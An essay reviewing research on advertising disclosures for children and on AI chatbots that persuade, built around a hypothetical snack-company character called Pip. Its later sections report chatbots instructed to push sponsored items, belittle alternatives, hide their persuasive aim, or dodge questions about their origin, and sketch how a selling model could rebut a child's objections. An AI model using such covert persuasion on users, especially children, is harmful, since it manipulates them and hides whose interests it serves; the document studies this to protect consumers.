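An operator could instead tell children what the advertiser wants. In *Strengthening Children's Advertising Defenses*, Rozendaal, Buijs and van Reijmersdal (2016) tried this with 159 Dutch children aged 8 to 10, who watched part of a television series and then a commercial for Nutella. Before the commercial break, some children got a warning about commercial intent: "commercials want you to like and buy their products". Others got one about manipulative intent: "commercials are not always fair, sometimes they tell things that are untrue". The channel's cartoon monster, Olec, gave each warning in text and speech.

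Neither warning significantly reduced the children's desire for Nutella. Desire averaged 3.07 out of 4 without a warning, 2.76 after the commercial warning and 2.60 after the manipulative one. But with only about 30 children in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The commercial warning did not significantly improve understanding either, perhaps because children already scored 3.27 out of 4 on selling intent without it.

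The warning about manipulation did make children more sceptical of the commercial (2.76 out of 4, against 2.17 without a warning), and the more sceptical children wanted Nutella less. Rozendaal and colleagues conclude that a feeling of distrust protects children better than knowledge, which takes more effort to use. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the scepticism questions were about whether the commercial was fair and truthful, and some children may have repeated what Olec had just told them.

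The snack company can't reasonably copy that warning, because if Pip says untrue things about snacks, the company should correct Pip. But it could truthfully tell children that Pip says only nice things about the snacks, which gives them a reason to doubt what Pip says. Nobody seems to have tested such a sentence.

### Which words

A full sentence works better than a tag, at least for older teenagers. When Lin and colleagues added hashtags such as "#Ad" to the end of the Heineken post, 69% of the students recognised it as an advertisement, only slightly more than the 65% who did so without a label. The figure rose to 80% when the post also opened with a sentence saying that Heineken sponsored it. That version included a brand tag too, so the sentence may not account for the whole increase. The students' critical attitudes and intention to buy were the same in all three groups.

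Even good small symbols do worse. Boerman, van Reijmersdal and Rozendaal (2023), in *Can an Awareness Campaign Boost the Effectiveness of Influencer Marketing Disclosures*, tested two icons that young people had helped to design. One read "#AD" and the other showed an influencer holding up a product with a price tag. The researchers placed an icon in the corner of a sponsored YouTube video for ten seconds, and 623 people aged 8 to 18 took part.

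When the researchers pointed to the icon and offered five possible meanings, 84% of participants chose the right one without any prior explanation. But only 19% of those whose video had the "#AD" icon, and 9% of those whose video had the influencer icon, correctly remembered seeing it. Neither icon improved recognition of the advertising. A one-minute film explaining the icon raised understanding to 92% but didn't get significantly more people to notice it. Teenagers could also miss Snapchat's light-grey "Ad", even though nearly all of them will know what it means if somebody points it out.

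Asking children to help with the wording seems worthwhile. To design a disclosure for children aged 6 to 12, De Jans, Vanwesenbeeck and colleagues first held workshops with 24 children aged 8 to 11 (*The Development and Testing of a Child-inspired Advertising Disclosure*, 2018). Spielvogel, Naderer and Matthes reported that children aged 10 and 11 recognised advertising better with the resulting design than with the existing label (*Again and again*, 2019).

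The disclosure on Austrian television, which Spielvogel and colleagues used in their experiment, reads "Sponsored by Product Placement". This is wording to avoid, because a 7-year-old is unlikely to know either term. In *Clear and Honest*, BBB National Programs asks advertisers to use simple, age-appropriate language. For Pip, that means "advert", "company", "wants you to" and "buy". Even "paid" could mislead children, because the company owns Pip and doesn't pay it.

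### Spoken or written

Written and spoken warnings both help, and the evidence doesn't show which is better. De Pauw, Hudders and Cauberghe (2018), in *Disclosing Brand Placement to Young Children*, showed 98 children aged 8 to 10 a cookery programme that featured a well-known ketchup. Some first read a warning that the programme contained advertising, shown beside a red triangle. Others heard the same words after an alarm sound.

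On a scale from 0 to 4, understanding of the advertising averaged 1.26 without a warning, 1.85 after a spoken warning and 2.18 after a written one. De Pauw and colleagues recommend the written warning because its gain over no warning was larger, but the difference between the two warnings was not significant (p = 0.29).

The children in that study had nothing else to look at while the warning was on screen. De Pauw and colleagues describe an earlier advergame experiment by An and Stern in which a voice-over reduced children's memory of the brand and their preference for it more than a visual break did. A player can hear a warning without looking away from the game. Boerman and van Reijmersdal caution that disclosures in that game and in another advergame did not improve children's understanding of the advertising. Children may have too little attention left for this while they play.

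A chat with Pip also keeps a child busy, so the company should give the disclosure in speech and text together. Some 6-year-olds can't read a whole sentence, and others play with the sound off. A plush toy without a screen can give the disclosure only in speech.

### Before or during the pitch

The notice should come first. In a second experiment, De Pauw and colleagues showed 142 children aged 8 to 10 a film excerpt that promoted a brand of sweets. The written warning appeared either before the excerpt or at the bottom of the screen throughout. Children who read it beforehand scored half a point higher on the same scale of 0 to 4. The experiment had no group without a warning, so it can only compare the two timings. The result fits with Rozendaal and colleagues' finding that adding a reminder during the Nutella commercial, a small picture of Olec with a red flag, made no difference.

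Showing the notice before the promotion is harder in a chat than on television, because a model can mention the snacks in the middle of a sentence about football. The operator would have to keep promotion out of Pip's ordinary replies and send it in a separate message after the notice has finished. When the girl writes that she is worn out, Pip would answer her without promoting the snacks.

Showing the notice before a pitch doesn't work if the company only wants children to grow fond of Pip, because there is no pitch. The company would have to explain that aim when the child first opens the app, and again from time to time.

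### How often

Spielvogel and colleagues edited a brand of cheeseballs into a three-minute *Alvin and the Chipmunks* cartoon, showed it to 105 Austrian children aged 6 to 11, and tracked the children's eyes. The cheeseballs appeared once before a commercial break and once after it. Some children saw no disclosure, some saw one at the beginning, and others saw it at the beginning, after the break and at the end.

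During the second appearance, children in the repeated group looked at the cheeseballs for about 15% of the time, compared with 24% with one disclosure and 22% with none. They also remembered the disclosure better. But repetition didn't directly improve their understanding of why the cheeseballs were there, and children who looked at the product less tended to understand less. Two-thirds of all the children didn't answer either of two simple questions about it correctly.

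The experiment can't separate the effect of repetition from that of recency. The second disclosure came just before the cheeseballs returned, and the third came after they had gone, so the benefit may have come from a fresh warning rather than a repeated one. Either way, the finding favours a short notice before every promotion over a single explanation at sign-up. BBB National Programs likewise advises repeating disclosures in longer advertisements. No experiment here lasted long enough to show whether children stop listening after many notices.

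### When the child is fond of the character

Boerman and van Reijmersdal also tested whether a parasocial relationship weakens the effect of a notice. They measured children's bond with Enzo Knol by asking, for example, whether they would be sorry if he stopped making videos. Recalling the notice helped children understand the selling intent, which lowered their liking for the brand by 0.99 points when the bond was weak and 0.63 when it was middling. When the bond was strong, the drop was 0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero, even though these children also understood that the video was meant to sell something.

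This result depends on the 28 children who recalled the notice, and it only just reached statistical significance. The bond also made no detectable difference to the indirect effect on wanting fish fingers. However, the bonds in this study were mostly weak. About 60% of the children never or almost never watched Knol, and a "strong" bond meant an average answer of "yes, maybe". A child who tells Pip about her day every evening may be much more attached than these children were.

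The notice can also affect the friendship. Boerman and van Reijmersdal describe another experiment in which the words "Contains advertising!" made young viewers dislike the advertising in a video more, which in turn made them trust the YouTuber less and feel less connected to him. This gives the snack company a commercial reason to make its notice easy to miss.

### When a disclosure backfires

Some disclosures have helped the advertiser. In De Pauw and colleagues' first experiment, children who got a written warning liked the ketchup more (3.97 out of 5) than those who got none (3.23). In the icon study, the picture of an influencer made young people less sceptical of the sponsored video. Naming a brand in a notice also gives the brand extra publicity. About 79% of all the children who saw the fish finger notice remembered the brand, compared with 56% of those who didn't see it.

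The most worrying results for a snack company concern how much children eat. Boerman and van Reijmersdal cite two studies of influencers promoting unhealthy food, one of them by Coates and colleagues (2019), in which a disclosure led children to eat more of the advertised product and more of the available snacks overall. Most of the other experiments measured only what children said they thought or wanted, so they could have missed an effect like this.

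One possible explanation is that a notice draws attention to the product. A child may also take the company's openness as a sign that it is honest. Hoek, Rozendaal and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Testing the Effectiveness of a Disclosure in Activating Children's Advertising Literacy* that realising a message is meant to make you want something may itself make you want it. A hungry 7-year-old could hear the disclosure "The company wants you to buy its snacks" as a suggestion.

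Relying on parents is no safer. *Sponsored Influencer Vlogs and Young Viewers* (Harms, Hoekstra and Bijmolt, 2022) reports an online experiment with 609 parents, each paired with a daughter aged 8 to 16. The sponsorship disclosure did not improve advertising literacy, and parental mediation (parents' efforts to guide how their children interpret media) backfired.

### Why the experiments disagree

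Hoek and colleagues used almost the same notice as Boerman and van Reijmersdal and found no effect. At a science museum in Amsterdam, 258 young people aged 7 to 16 watched a video in which a YouTuber makes pizzas at a popular chain and takes them to a school. Half first saw a ten-second notice that the chain had paid him to advertise, and the others saw a black screen for the same length of time.

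Of the participants who had the notice, 78% reported seeing a text, and 71% of these picked the correct wording from a list. Yet the notice didn't improve their understanding or make them more critical, and age made no difference. Hoek and colleagues measured understanding and how critical participants were with a questionnaire and a task in which participants sorted words such as "buy" and "weather" as fast as they could.

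The researchers suspect that the pizza chain was so prominent that nobody needed to be told the video contained advertising. A comparison across the three Dutch video experiments supports this explanation. In all three, participants rated on a scale from 1 to 6 whether the video contained advertising and whether a brand had sponsored it.

| Experiment | No notice | Notice | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
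| Fish fingers, ten-second text | 3.55 | about 4.59 | about 1.0 |
| Pizza, ten-second text | 4.66 | 4.82 | 0.16 |
| Ice lolly or cupcakes, "#AD" icon | 4.43 | 4.68 | 0.25 |

The notice helped when children were unsure but did little when most had already guessed. Three experiments with different videos and age groups can't prove this pattern, but it makes sense. If it holds, a disclosure should help more with Pip's aside about being worn out than with a chat that opens with the company's logo and a picture of the packet.

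Results also depend on what researchers measure. *Sponsored!*, a review chapter covering 46 experiments on influencer marketing, concludes that disclosures generally improve advertising literacy but can reduce persuasion, increase it or leave it unchanged. Results therefore tend to favour disclosure when researchers test whether participants recognised an advert, but often don't when they test whether participants want the product. Analysing only the participants who remembered the notice makes the effect look even larger.

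An operator can reasonably expect a prominent, plainly worded notice to help many children recognise advertising they would otherwise miss, but not to make them want the product less.

### Three disclosures for Pip

These drafts go from the least to the most explanation.

- **Label:** "Advert", in large letters on the promotional message.
- **Spoken sentence:** "This is an advert. The snack company wants you to buy its snacks."
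- **Full statement:** "A snack company made Pip. It wants you to like Pip, so that you'll like its snacks and ask a grown-up to buy them. The company tells Pip to say only nice things about the snacks. You can say no and still talk to Pip."

A voice other than Pip's should read the second and third aloud while the words appear on screen, for the same reason Kunkel suggested keeping a programme's characters out of its bumpers. The company would use its real name. The last sentence of the full statement is there because a child may worry that refusing the snacks will upset the dragon.

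The judgements in this table are inferences from the experiments above and from what children understand at each age. Nobody has tested these wordings.

| Age | Label | Spoken sentence | Full statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 | Useless, since most can't read it | They can hear it but probably won't know what an advert is for | Far too long |
| 6 to 7 | Little use; many won't read it or connect it with selling | Some will follow it; not safe to rely on | Too many ideas at once; they may keep only "a company made Pip" |
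| 8 to 9 | A weak reminder for those who notice it | The best fit, because most can understand selling when something prompts them | They will probably follow the part about buying, but not the part about liking |
| 10 to 12 | A reminder, not enough alone | Clear, but leaves out the attempt to make them like the brand | The best fit, though many will need the link between Pip and the snacks explained |
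| 13 to 17 | Most know what it means, and many will miss it | Clear, but may sound childish | Suitable once reworded for their age |

For children aged 8 to 10, the company could play the spoken sentence before every promotion, keep the label on the message, and use the full statement when a child first meets Pip and every few weeks after that. The full statement is about 45 words long and takes about 20 seconds to say, which is too long to repeat before each mention of a snack.

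None of the three is good enough for 6- and 7-year-olds, who also use Pip. The company shouldn't have Pip sell to them at all unless a test shows that they understand more than assumed here. Where a law or code bans the advertisement itself, no disclosure wording makes it permissible.

### Testing comprehension before launch

Adults at the snack company can't tell by reading a notice whether a 7-year-old will understand it. Tests need to measure both whether children notice the disclosure during a real chat and whether they understand it, because the icon study showed that the gap between the two can be large.

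1. Recruit at least 120 children in each age band, with their parents' consent, and include weak readers. Tell them the test is about chatting with Pip, and explain the real purpose afterwards.
2. Assign half of them at random to a chat with the disclosure. The rest have the same chat with a neutral sentence in its place, such as "Pip has something to tell you."
3. Let each child chat for about ten minutes, with one promotion along the way.
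4. Ask, "Why did Pip talk about the snacks?" and write down the answer before offering any choices.
5. Read two questions aloud, each with four pictures to point at and an "I don't know" button. Who wanted Pip to talk about the snacks? What do they want you to do? Include tempting wrong answers, such as "Pip, because Pip loves snacks".
6. Ask which message the child saw, and offer several that never appeared.
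7. Ask how much the child would like the snack, and compare the two groups.

The last question about the message needs made-up answer options because children often say they saw things they didn't. In the cheeseball experiment, the reported odds imply that more than half of the children who were shown no disclosure said they had seen one. Spielvogel and colleagues' questions are a good model for the fifth step because one of their wrong answers was that the chipmunks simply liked cheeseballs.

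None of these experiments includes a pass mark, so the operator has to choose one and justify it. A reasonable mark is for 80% of the children who received the disclosure in each age band, or 48 out of 60, to answer both picture questions correctly. A child who guesses has a 1 in 16 chance of getting both right.

A simple majority would be too low, because a notice could pass while leaving almost half of its audience uninformed. The fish finger notice, with 48% correct recall, would nearly have passed. No notice would reach a mark close to 100%, since some children in any test are bored or distracted. Once someone pointed out the icon, 84% of participants understood it, which suggests that good wording can reach 80%, though many of those participants were teenagers. Reaching 80% in a live chat is much harder, as it should be, because the child also has to notice the disclosure unaided.

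In a test of 60 children, a score of exactly 80% means the true figure probably lies between 68% and 88%. A notice that only 65% of children understand would pass about once in a hundred tests. Even at the 80% pass mark, 20,000 of every 100,000 children would not know what the company wanted, so an operator shouldn't treat a pass as permission to advertise without limit.

If a disclosure fails, the tester can show it again and ask what it means. Children who now answer correctly had missed it the first time, so the company should make it more prominent. Children who still can't answer need simpler words. If the group with the disclosure wants the snack clearly more than the other group, the company should not use that disclosure, however well children understood it. With 60 children per group, the test will reliably detect only a difference of about half a standard deviation or more, so it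 could miss a smaller increase in wanting the snack.

With Pip, the 8- to 10-year-olds will most likely pass and the 6- and 7-year-olds will fail. If so, the company would have to either start asking children's ages so it can switch off the promotions for the youngest, or remove the snack line for everyone, which is simpler.

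## Whether disclosure still works when the advertiser is a chatbot

A child can understand a notice and still want the snack. The video and television experiments tested notices alongside advertisements that couldn't respond to the viewer, but Pip can. If a boy hears that the company wants him to buy its snacks and answers that he prefers crisps, a model instructed to sell can ask which crisps he likes and tell him that the dragon's are crunchier.

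### What conversation adds to an advertisement

Conversation lets an advertiser adapt its case and answer objections, but it also blurs the line between helping and selling. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that worked advertisements into its ordinary answers. When one participant asked for a cover letter, the chatbot put the advertisement in the letter itself, describing how the applicant, a teacher, used the design platform Canva to make classroom materials.

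In the experiment, 179 American adults used the chatbot for about half an hour, believing the study was about its personality. Some saw no ads, some saw unlabeled ads, and the rest saw a small blue "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of every reply that contained an ad. About half of those shown the link didn't notice it, and only three or four clicked on it.

Most participants in the advertising groups noticed products or brands in the answers, but many took them for ordinary suggestions. Some thought the advertisers' links were references, which made the chatbot seem more credible. About 18 people asked the chatbot about the advertising. One asked whether anyone was paying it to advertise, and later complained that it had said no. A child who wonders why Pip keeps mentioning snacks will probably ask Pip too, since that is easier than finding a link.

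Each group in Tang and colleagues' experiment had only about 30 people, and the models used, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, are now old. The experiment measured what participants noticed and thought rather than what they chose. It is good evidence that people overlook a small label, but it can't show whether a label protects people who do see it.

### A warning and a label on a real choice

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested a more prominent disclosure. They asked 2,012 American adults who regularly read e-books to choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. Some used an ordinary search page, while others talked with a chatbot running on one of five models, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5. Each time the chatbot searched the catalogue, it showed five books, one of which the software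 had randomly picked as sponsored.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but didn't push them | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
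| Persuading chatbot with instructions to hide its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Chance alone would have produced about 20%, so the search page barely affected what people chose. Replacing it with a neutral chatbot also made little difference, but instructing the chatbot to persuade raised sponsored choices by 34.4 percentage points. This is the with-and-without comparison that Qiu and Mei propose, and by that measure the instruction accounts for more than half of the sponsored choices. The five models did not differ significantly.

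The warning and labels lowered sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. This doesn't show that labels are useless, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 12.6 points to a rise of 1.1. With about 400 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more. Detecting a difference of 5.7 points would take nearly 1,200 people per group. The labelled group was also tested in a separate study, two weeks after the unlabelled group, so people were not randomly assigned to see the labels.

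To measure detection accuracy, the researchers asked participants afterwards whether they had noticed any bias in the chatbot's recommendations. Those who said yes then picked the books they thought it had favoured. The score is the share of those picks that were sponsored, and anyone who had noticed no bias scored zero. When the chatbot persuaded without labels, only 22.3% of participants reported any bias, but they were usually right about which books it had favoured.

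The 35.1% probably understates what people in the labelled group knew. Someone who had read every label might still answer no to the question about bias because she didn't think open promotion counted as bias.

Besides praising sponsored books, the models instructed to persuade described them at greater length (67 more words on average in the unlabelled chats) and linked them to the reader's tastes much more often. They also attached warnings to the other books or gave them a flat sentence each. Readers' choice of a sponsored book was more strongly associated with this poor treatment of the alternatives than with any tactic that promoted the sponsored book. The models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so this is a correlation.

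The full statement drafted for Pip has a weakness. It tells children that Pip says only nice things about the snacks, but a child who knows this could still fail to notice that Pip is promoting them when it responds to her apple with "Apples are OK, I suppose."

Models that had to hide their aim promoted the sponsored books less heavily, and a third fewer people chose one. People still chose sponsored books far more often than with the neutral chatbot, and they rarely noticed the promotion. A company that cared more about avoiding complaints than maximizing sales might prefer concealment.

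After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead, and roughly a third in every group kept the book. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. In the three groups where a chatbot had tried to persuade participants, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it.

The fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels all along, so they apparently learned something from the explanation that they hadn't learned from the labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that a label marks a product as sponsored but doesn't help people recognize the chatbot's arguments as persuasion.

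Readers who saw the label may have taken the sponsored book because they liked the sound of it, which would not obviously be a mistake. The software chose that book at random from five that suited the request, so it was usually about as good as the others.

### Identity disclosure compared with intent disclosure

The clearest evidence for explaining a chatbot's aim comes from a study of political persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, recruited 1,500 British adults in late July 2026, days before the EU's rule on identity disclosure took effect. Participants rated their support for one of 60 policies from 0 to 100, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for it, and then rated their support again. The researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people with facts and evidence and not to reveal that goal.

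One group saw no notice. A second group received an identity disclosure, a card stating that they were talking with an AI chatbot and not a person, followed by a banner that stayed above and below the chat. A third group received an intent disclosure. Their card also stated that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, named the position it would argue for, and quoted the instructions, including the order not to reveal its goal. Their banner read in part "this AI chatbot is instructed to change your opinion".

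Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a notice, 13.1 with the identity disclosure and 6.3 with the intent disclosure. After statistical adjustment, the intent disclosure reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with the identity disclosure (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). The estimated shift was also smaller with the intent disclosure than with no notice on all 60 policies. The identity disclosure made practically no difference, and the researchers could rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction.

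Nearly 98% of those who saw the identity disclosure remembered it, but they learned nothing new from it. At least 98% of participants in every group knew that they had talked with an AI, and 29.5% of those who had seen no notice mistakenly remembered one. This is consistent with the three Dutch video experiments, in which notices helped most when children were unsure whether they were watching advertising.

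The intent disclosure changed how participants responded to the chatbot, even though they all already knew it came from a campaign promoting the policy. Those who saw the disclosure argued back more in their heads and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They also felt about 5 points colder towards the chatbot on a scale of 0 to 100, though they weren't significantly angrier. They didn't cut the conversation short, but nobody could leave before the second round, and in real life some people would have closed the chat on reading the disclosure.

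They also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. A company that can choose between the two disclosures therefore has a commercial reason to say only that its character is an AI.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the intent disclosure only as a whole, so their results don't show which part of it worked. Learning that the chatbot had been told to hide its goal may have been enough to make people suspicious. An honest snack company wouldn't give Pip that instruction, so its disclosure would have less to reveal and might work less well.

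### Why the results differ

The table shows how much each disclosure reduced the chatbot's influence. The second row counts only the sponsored choices above the 26.8% that the neutral chatbot produced.

| Disclosure and measure | Without it | With it | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning and label: people choosing a sponsored book | 61.2% | 55.5% | 9% lower |
| Warning and label: rise over the neutral chatbot | 34.4 points | 28.7 points | 17% lower |
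| Identity disclosure: shift in support for a policy | 12.6 points | 13.1 points | 4% higher |
| Intent disclosure: shift in support for a policy | 12.6 points | 6.3 points | 50% lower |

The measured effect of a disclosure depends on the baseline. In the first two rows, the effect of the same label nearly doubles when the baseline changes. Support for a policy has an obvious baseline, each person's rating before the chat, but the book experiment has several possible baselines, and none is clearly the right one. This is one reason not to conclude from the table that an intent disclosure works three to five times as well as a label.

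The estimates are also uncertain. Assuming the figures in the "Without it" column are exact, the 17% fall could be anything from a 37% fall to a 3% rise, and the 50% fall could be between about 35% and 73%. The two ranges overlap slightly.

Persuasion also affects opinions and choices differently, so a disclosure can weaken a chatbot's effect on a reader's opinion without changing her choice. Suppose she would rate the sponsored book 6 out of 10 and its best rival 6.5, and the chatbot's praise raises the sponsored book to 8. A disclosure that halves the increase leaves the book at 7, and she still chooses it. If the rival had started at 7.5, the same disclosure would have led her to choose the rival instead.

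People may have had more reason to resist in the policy experiment, since they might want to defend a political opinion, while the books were free and all roughly suited what they had asked for. Some participants who had just read that a chatbot wanted to change their minds may also have understated how much their opinions had changed to avoid looking easily led, whereas it is harder to hide influence when choosing a book.

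The content of the disclosure may still have mattered. Participants in the book experiment learned that the chatbot would promote some books and which ones. Those in the policy experiment learned what effect the chatbot was meant to have on them and what methods it would use, which is much closer to the definition of an intent disclosure.

The models' instructions differed as well. In the book experiment, the model in the labelled group had information about the labels, and it sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. In the policy experiment, the chatbot had the same instructions in every group and no information about which notice the participant had seen. The researchers could therefore attribute the difference to the notice, but a real operator's chatbot would probably have information about its own disclosure and could persuade a user to discount it. If a child tells Pip,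 "That was an advert," a model with instructions to sell could answer, "Yes, because they're so good that everyone should hear about them!"

The comparison between identity disclosure and intent disclosure is the firmest result because one randomised experiment tested both. None of these studies compared a sponsorship label with an intent disclosure on the same task. An operator who expects an intent disclosure to halve Pip's influence on children's snack choices would be extrapolating from a result about British adults' political opinions.

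### Children's trust in talking machines

The adults learned nothing from the identity disclosure because they already knew what they were talking to, but young children may be less sure. In *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot*, Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025) had 23 children aged 5 and 6 make up stories with Fluffo, an animated red panda that ran on GPT-4. The children also made up stories with a parent, and then with Fluffo and the parent together. Only two of the children had used an AI chatbot before.

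Afterwards, the researchers asked yes-or-no questions about what Fluffo and the parent could do, such as whether they could see, feel happy, pretend or understand. Each kind of ability was scored from 0 to 5.

| Ability | Fluffo | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing and understanding | 4.44 | 4.85 |
| Perceiving, such as seeing and hearing | 4.00 | 4.95 |
| Imagining | 3.71 | 4.57 |
| Feeling | 3.57 | 4.86 |

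Children who tend to say yes would raise all these scores, and the study had no less human-like chatbot for comparison. Even so, the children clearly thought Fluffo knew a lot. Kim and colleagues did not test whether the children trusted what Fluffo told them, and the chatbot was not selling anything.

Given these scores, an identity disclosure would probably do little for the youngest users. A 6-year-old can accept that Pip is a computer program and still believe that it knows a lot about snacks. The researchers had also encouraged families to get to know Fluffo by asking it questions, such as what its favourite food was. If Pip's prompt supplies a brand name as the answer, a child who asks the same question will trigger the advertisement herself.

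In *Children conform, adults resist* (2018), Vollmer, Read and colleagues tested whether children go along with a machine that is plainly wrong. They adapted a conformity test by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which a person has to say which of three lines matches another line after hearing other people give the same wrong answer. Three small humanoid robots took the place of the other people. The researchers tested 43 British children aged 7 to 9, about half of them with the robots and half alone.

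Children with the robots did worse than children who worked alone when the robots gave a wrong answer, but about as well when the robots were right, so the robots weren't merely distracting. Of the mistakes children made after the robots answered wrongly, 74% matched the robots' answer. Random mistakes would have matched it only about half the time, since each question had two wrong lines. Adults in a parallel experiment conformed to a group of people but not to the robots.

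The children may have been deferring to the adult experimenter who had introduced the robots, rather than to the robots. Vollmer and colleagues reply that a robot usually has an owner, whose influence it could pass on. Pip's position is much like this, with a snack company in place of the experimenter. But Pip is one character on a screen, and part of the pressure in the experiment came from three robots agreeing.

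Older children don't always follow a robot. In *Who will you imitate?*, Pusceddu, Cocchella and colleagues (2025) had 72 Italian children aged 9 to 14 play a miming game in groups of four, led by the same type of robot. For some actions the robot made an odd gesture, such as tilting like a gliding plane for "fly". The children tended to copy one another instead, but they were more likely to copy the robot when the quickest members of their group did so first.

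These children had been learning to program the robot, so they had a fair idea of how it worked, and they had friends beside them to copy. A girl talking to Pip alone in her bedroom has neither advantage. Pusceddu and colleagues also describe their earlier experiment, in which children and teenagers rarely changed their strategy in a team game on a robot's advice, especially after it had made mistakes. Bad advice from Pip is harder to notice, because a child doesn't lose points when a recommended snack turns out to be ordinary.

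Teenagers can give in to a machine that argues with them. In *Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2026) had 22 Swedish students, aged 16.5 on average, each solve a geometry problem with a talking robot head. The problem was based on their classwork. In the last part, the robot insisted that one angle was four times as large as another, when it was twice as large. All the students had already produced evidence for the right answer.

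Three of the 22 students accepted the robot's wrong answer as soon as it disagreed with them. The other 19 debated the point with it, and it offered them up to six arguments, such as that the angle looked four times as large. Eleven of them then accepted the wrong answer and eight held out, so the robot had persuaded 14 students in all.

This illustrates how a persuader can answer back, but González-Oliveras and colleagues had no comparison group that heard the same wrong claim without the arguments. A few students may also have agreed just to finish the session. Nearly all the students were boys from a single class. The researchers treat their explanations as ideas for later studies to test, including the idea that students who often use AI chatbots may resist persuasion less.

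The students didn't know that one of the two experimenters in the room was picking the robot's lines from a prepared list. A language model could instead tailor its arguments to each student's objections, as the shopping chatbots tailored theirs to each reader. The students could also rely on a theorem, but a tired 9-year-old has none to help her judge whether snacks will make her feel better.

### An experiment with children

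None of the experiments above had a chatbot advertise to children, and the adult results don't show whether an intent disclosure would help children more or less than adults. It might help them more because it would tell them more that they didn't know. But when a cartoon monster told Dutch children that commercials are meant to make them like and buy products, the disclosure didn't significantly reduce their desire for Nutella, so it might also help them less.

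To test this, researchers could have children aged 8 to 10 chat with a character like Pip for ten minutes and then choose one of five packs of stickers to take home. Stickers are better than snacks because some disclosures have led children to eat more. The researchers should invent the sticker brands so that no child already has a favourite. The software would randomly choose which pack the character promotes to each child, as Salvi and colleagues did with books, so that a more attractive pack doesn't distort the result.

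| Group | What the character does | What the child is told |
|---|---|---|
| No promotion | Chats about stickers in general | A neutral sentence |
| No disclosure | Promotes one pack | A neutral sentence |
| Identity disclosure | Promotes one pack | "This character is a computer program, not a person." |
| Sponsorship label | Promotes one pack | "Advert", on the promotional message |
| Intent disclosure | Promotes one pack | "This is an advert. The sticker company wants you to pick its stickers." |

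Testing the label and the intent disclosure in the same experiment would allow a comparison that the adult studies can't provide. The model should get identical instructions in the four promoting groups and not be told about the disclosure, as in the policy experiment. An adult should read each reply before the child hears it, as Kim and colleagues arranged to keep Fluffo's messages suitable.

The researchers should record each child's choice before asking why the character talked about that pack, because the question could act as a warning. Afterwards they should explain everything and let the children swap. If many children in the intent disclosure group swap, they probably hadn't taken in the disclosure.

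About 170 children per group, or 850 in all, would be enough to detect a fall in choices of the promoted product from 60% to 45%. Detecting a smaller effect would require far more children. Testing teenagers as well would require another 850 participants and wording that doesn't sound childish to them.

The experiment would be more useful if some children watched a recording of the character making the same pitch, with or without the intent disclosure. If the disclosure helps these children more than it helps those who chat with the character, conversation weakens its effect. This comparison would need about twice as many children per group.

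The researchers could also bring the children back every few days for a month and offer a new choice each time. All three adult experiments tested a single session. A month would give the children time to grow fond of the character and to stop listening to the notice. If by then they can still explain what the company wants but take the promoted pack as often as children who heard no notice, clearer wording won't solve the problem, and the company would have to stop the promotion to protect them.

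## How a model should handle an operator's commercial instructions

In the experiments with adults, the chatbots promoted whatever they were instructed to promote. A model could also refuse such an instruction or follow only part of it, depending largely on how its developer trained it. The big developers publish rules describing the behaviour they aim for. These rules cover conflicts between operators and users in some detail but hardly mention selling to children.

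### What developers' published rules allow

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's public Model Spec sorts instructions into five levels of authority (OpenAI, 2025). Root rules come from OpenAI, and nobody can override them. System rules also come from OpenAI, but they can vary with things like the user's age. The operator's instructions come next (OpenAI calls operators "developers"), followed by the user's, and then by guidelines, which are defaults that context alone can override. If the snack company and a child want different things from Pip, Pip should follow the company's instructions unless a root or system rule applies.

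OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compared the old and new editions and found the ranking "fundamentally unchanged". *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most rules are still defaults that users and operators can change, and that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully follow the document.

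One example in the 2025 edition is close to Pip's situation. A shop called Acme tells its chatbot not to bring up other shops and, if a customer asks about them, to steer the conversation back to Acme's products without criticizing the others. OpenAI wants the model to comply. This seems fine for an adult on a shop's website, who expects the shop to promote its own products, but a 7-year-old who came to talk about dragons doesn't expect that.

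The Model Spec forbids the model from pursuing revenue, but only revenue for OpenAI and other companies that provide language models. If someone short of money asks about upgrading from the free version of ChatGPT, the model should tell them the free version may be enough. A snack company isn't a model provider, so this rule doesn't stop Pip from pushing a bigger packet. The Model Spec also forbids the model from steering users towards an agenda "of its own", but Pip's agenda is the company's.

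By default, the honesty rule forbids the model to lie or to withhold information that would materially change what the user understands. That should cover the reason Pip praises the snacks, but an operator can override the default with an explicit instruction. In OpenAI's example, a company has built a bot called Fred on GPT-4 and doesn't want users to know this. When a user asks, Fred says it isn't sure, and OpenAI marks that reply as correct. OpenAI adds that misleading people with a model's output may break its usage policies. A snack company that told Pip to dodge questions about advertising could therefore find some support in the Model Spec but still lose its account.

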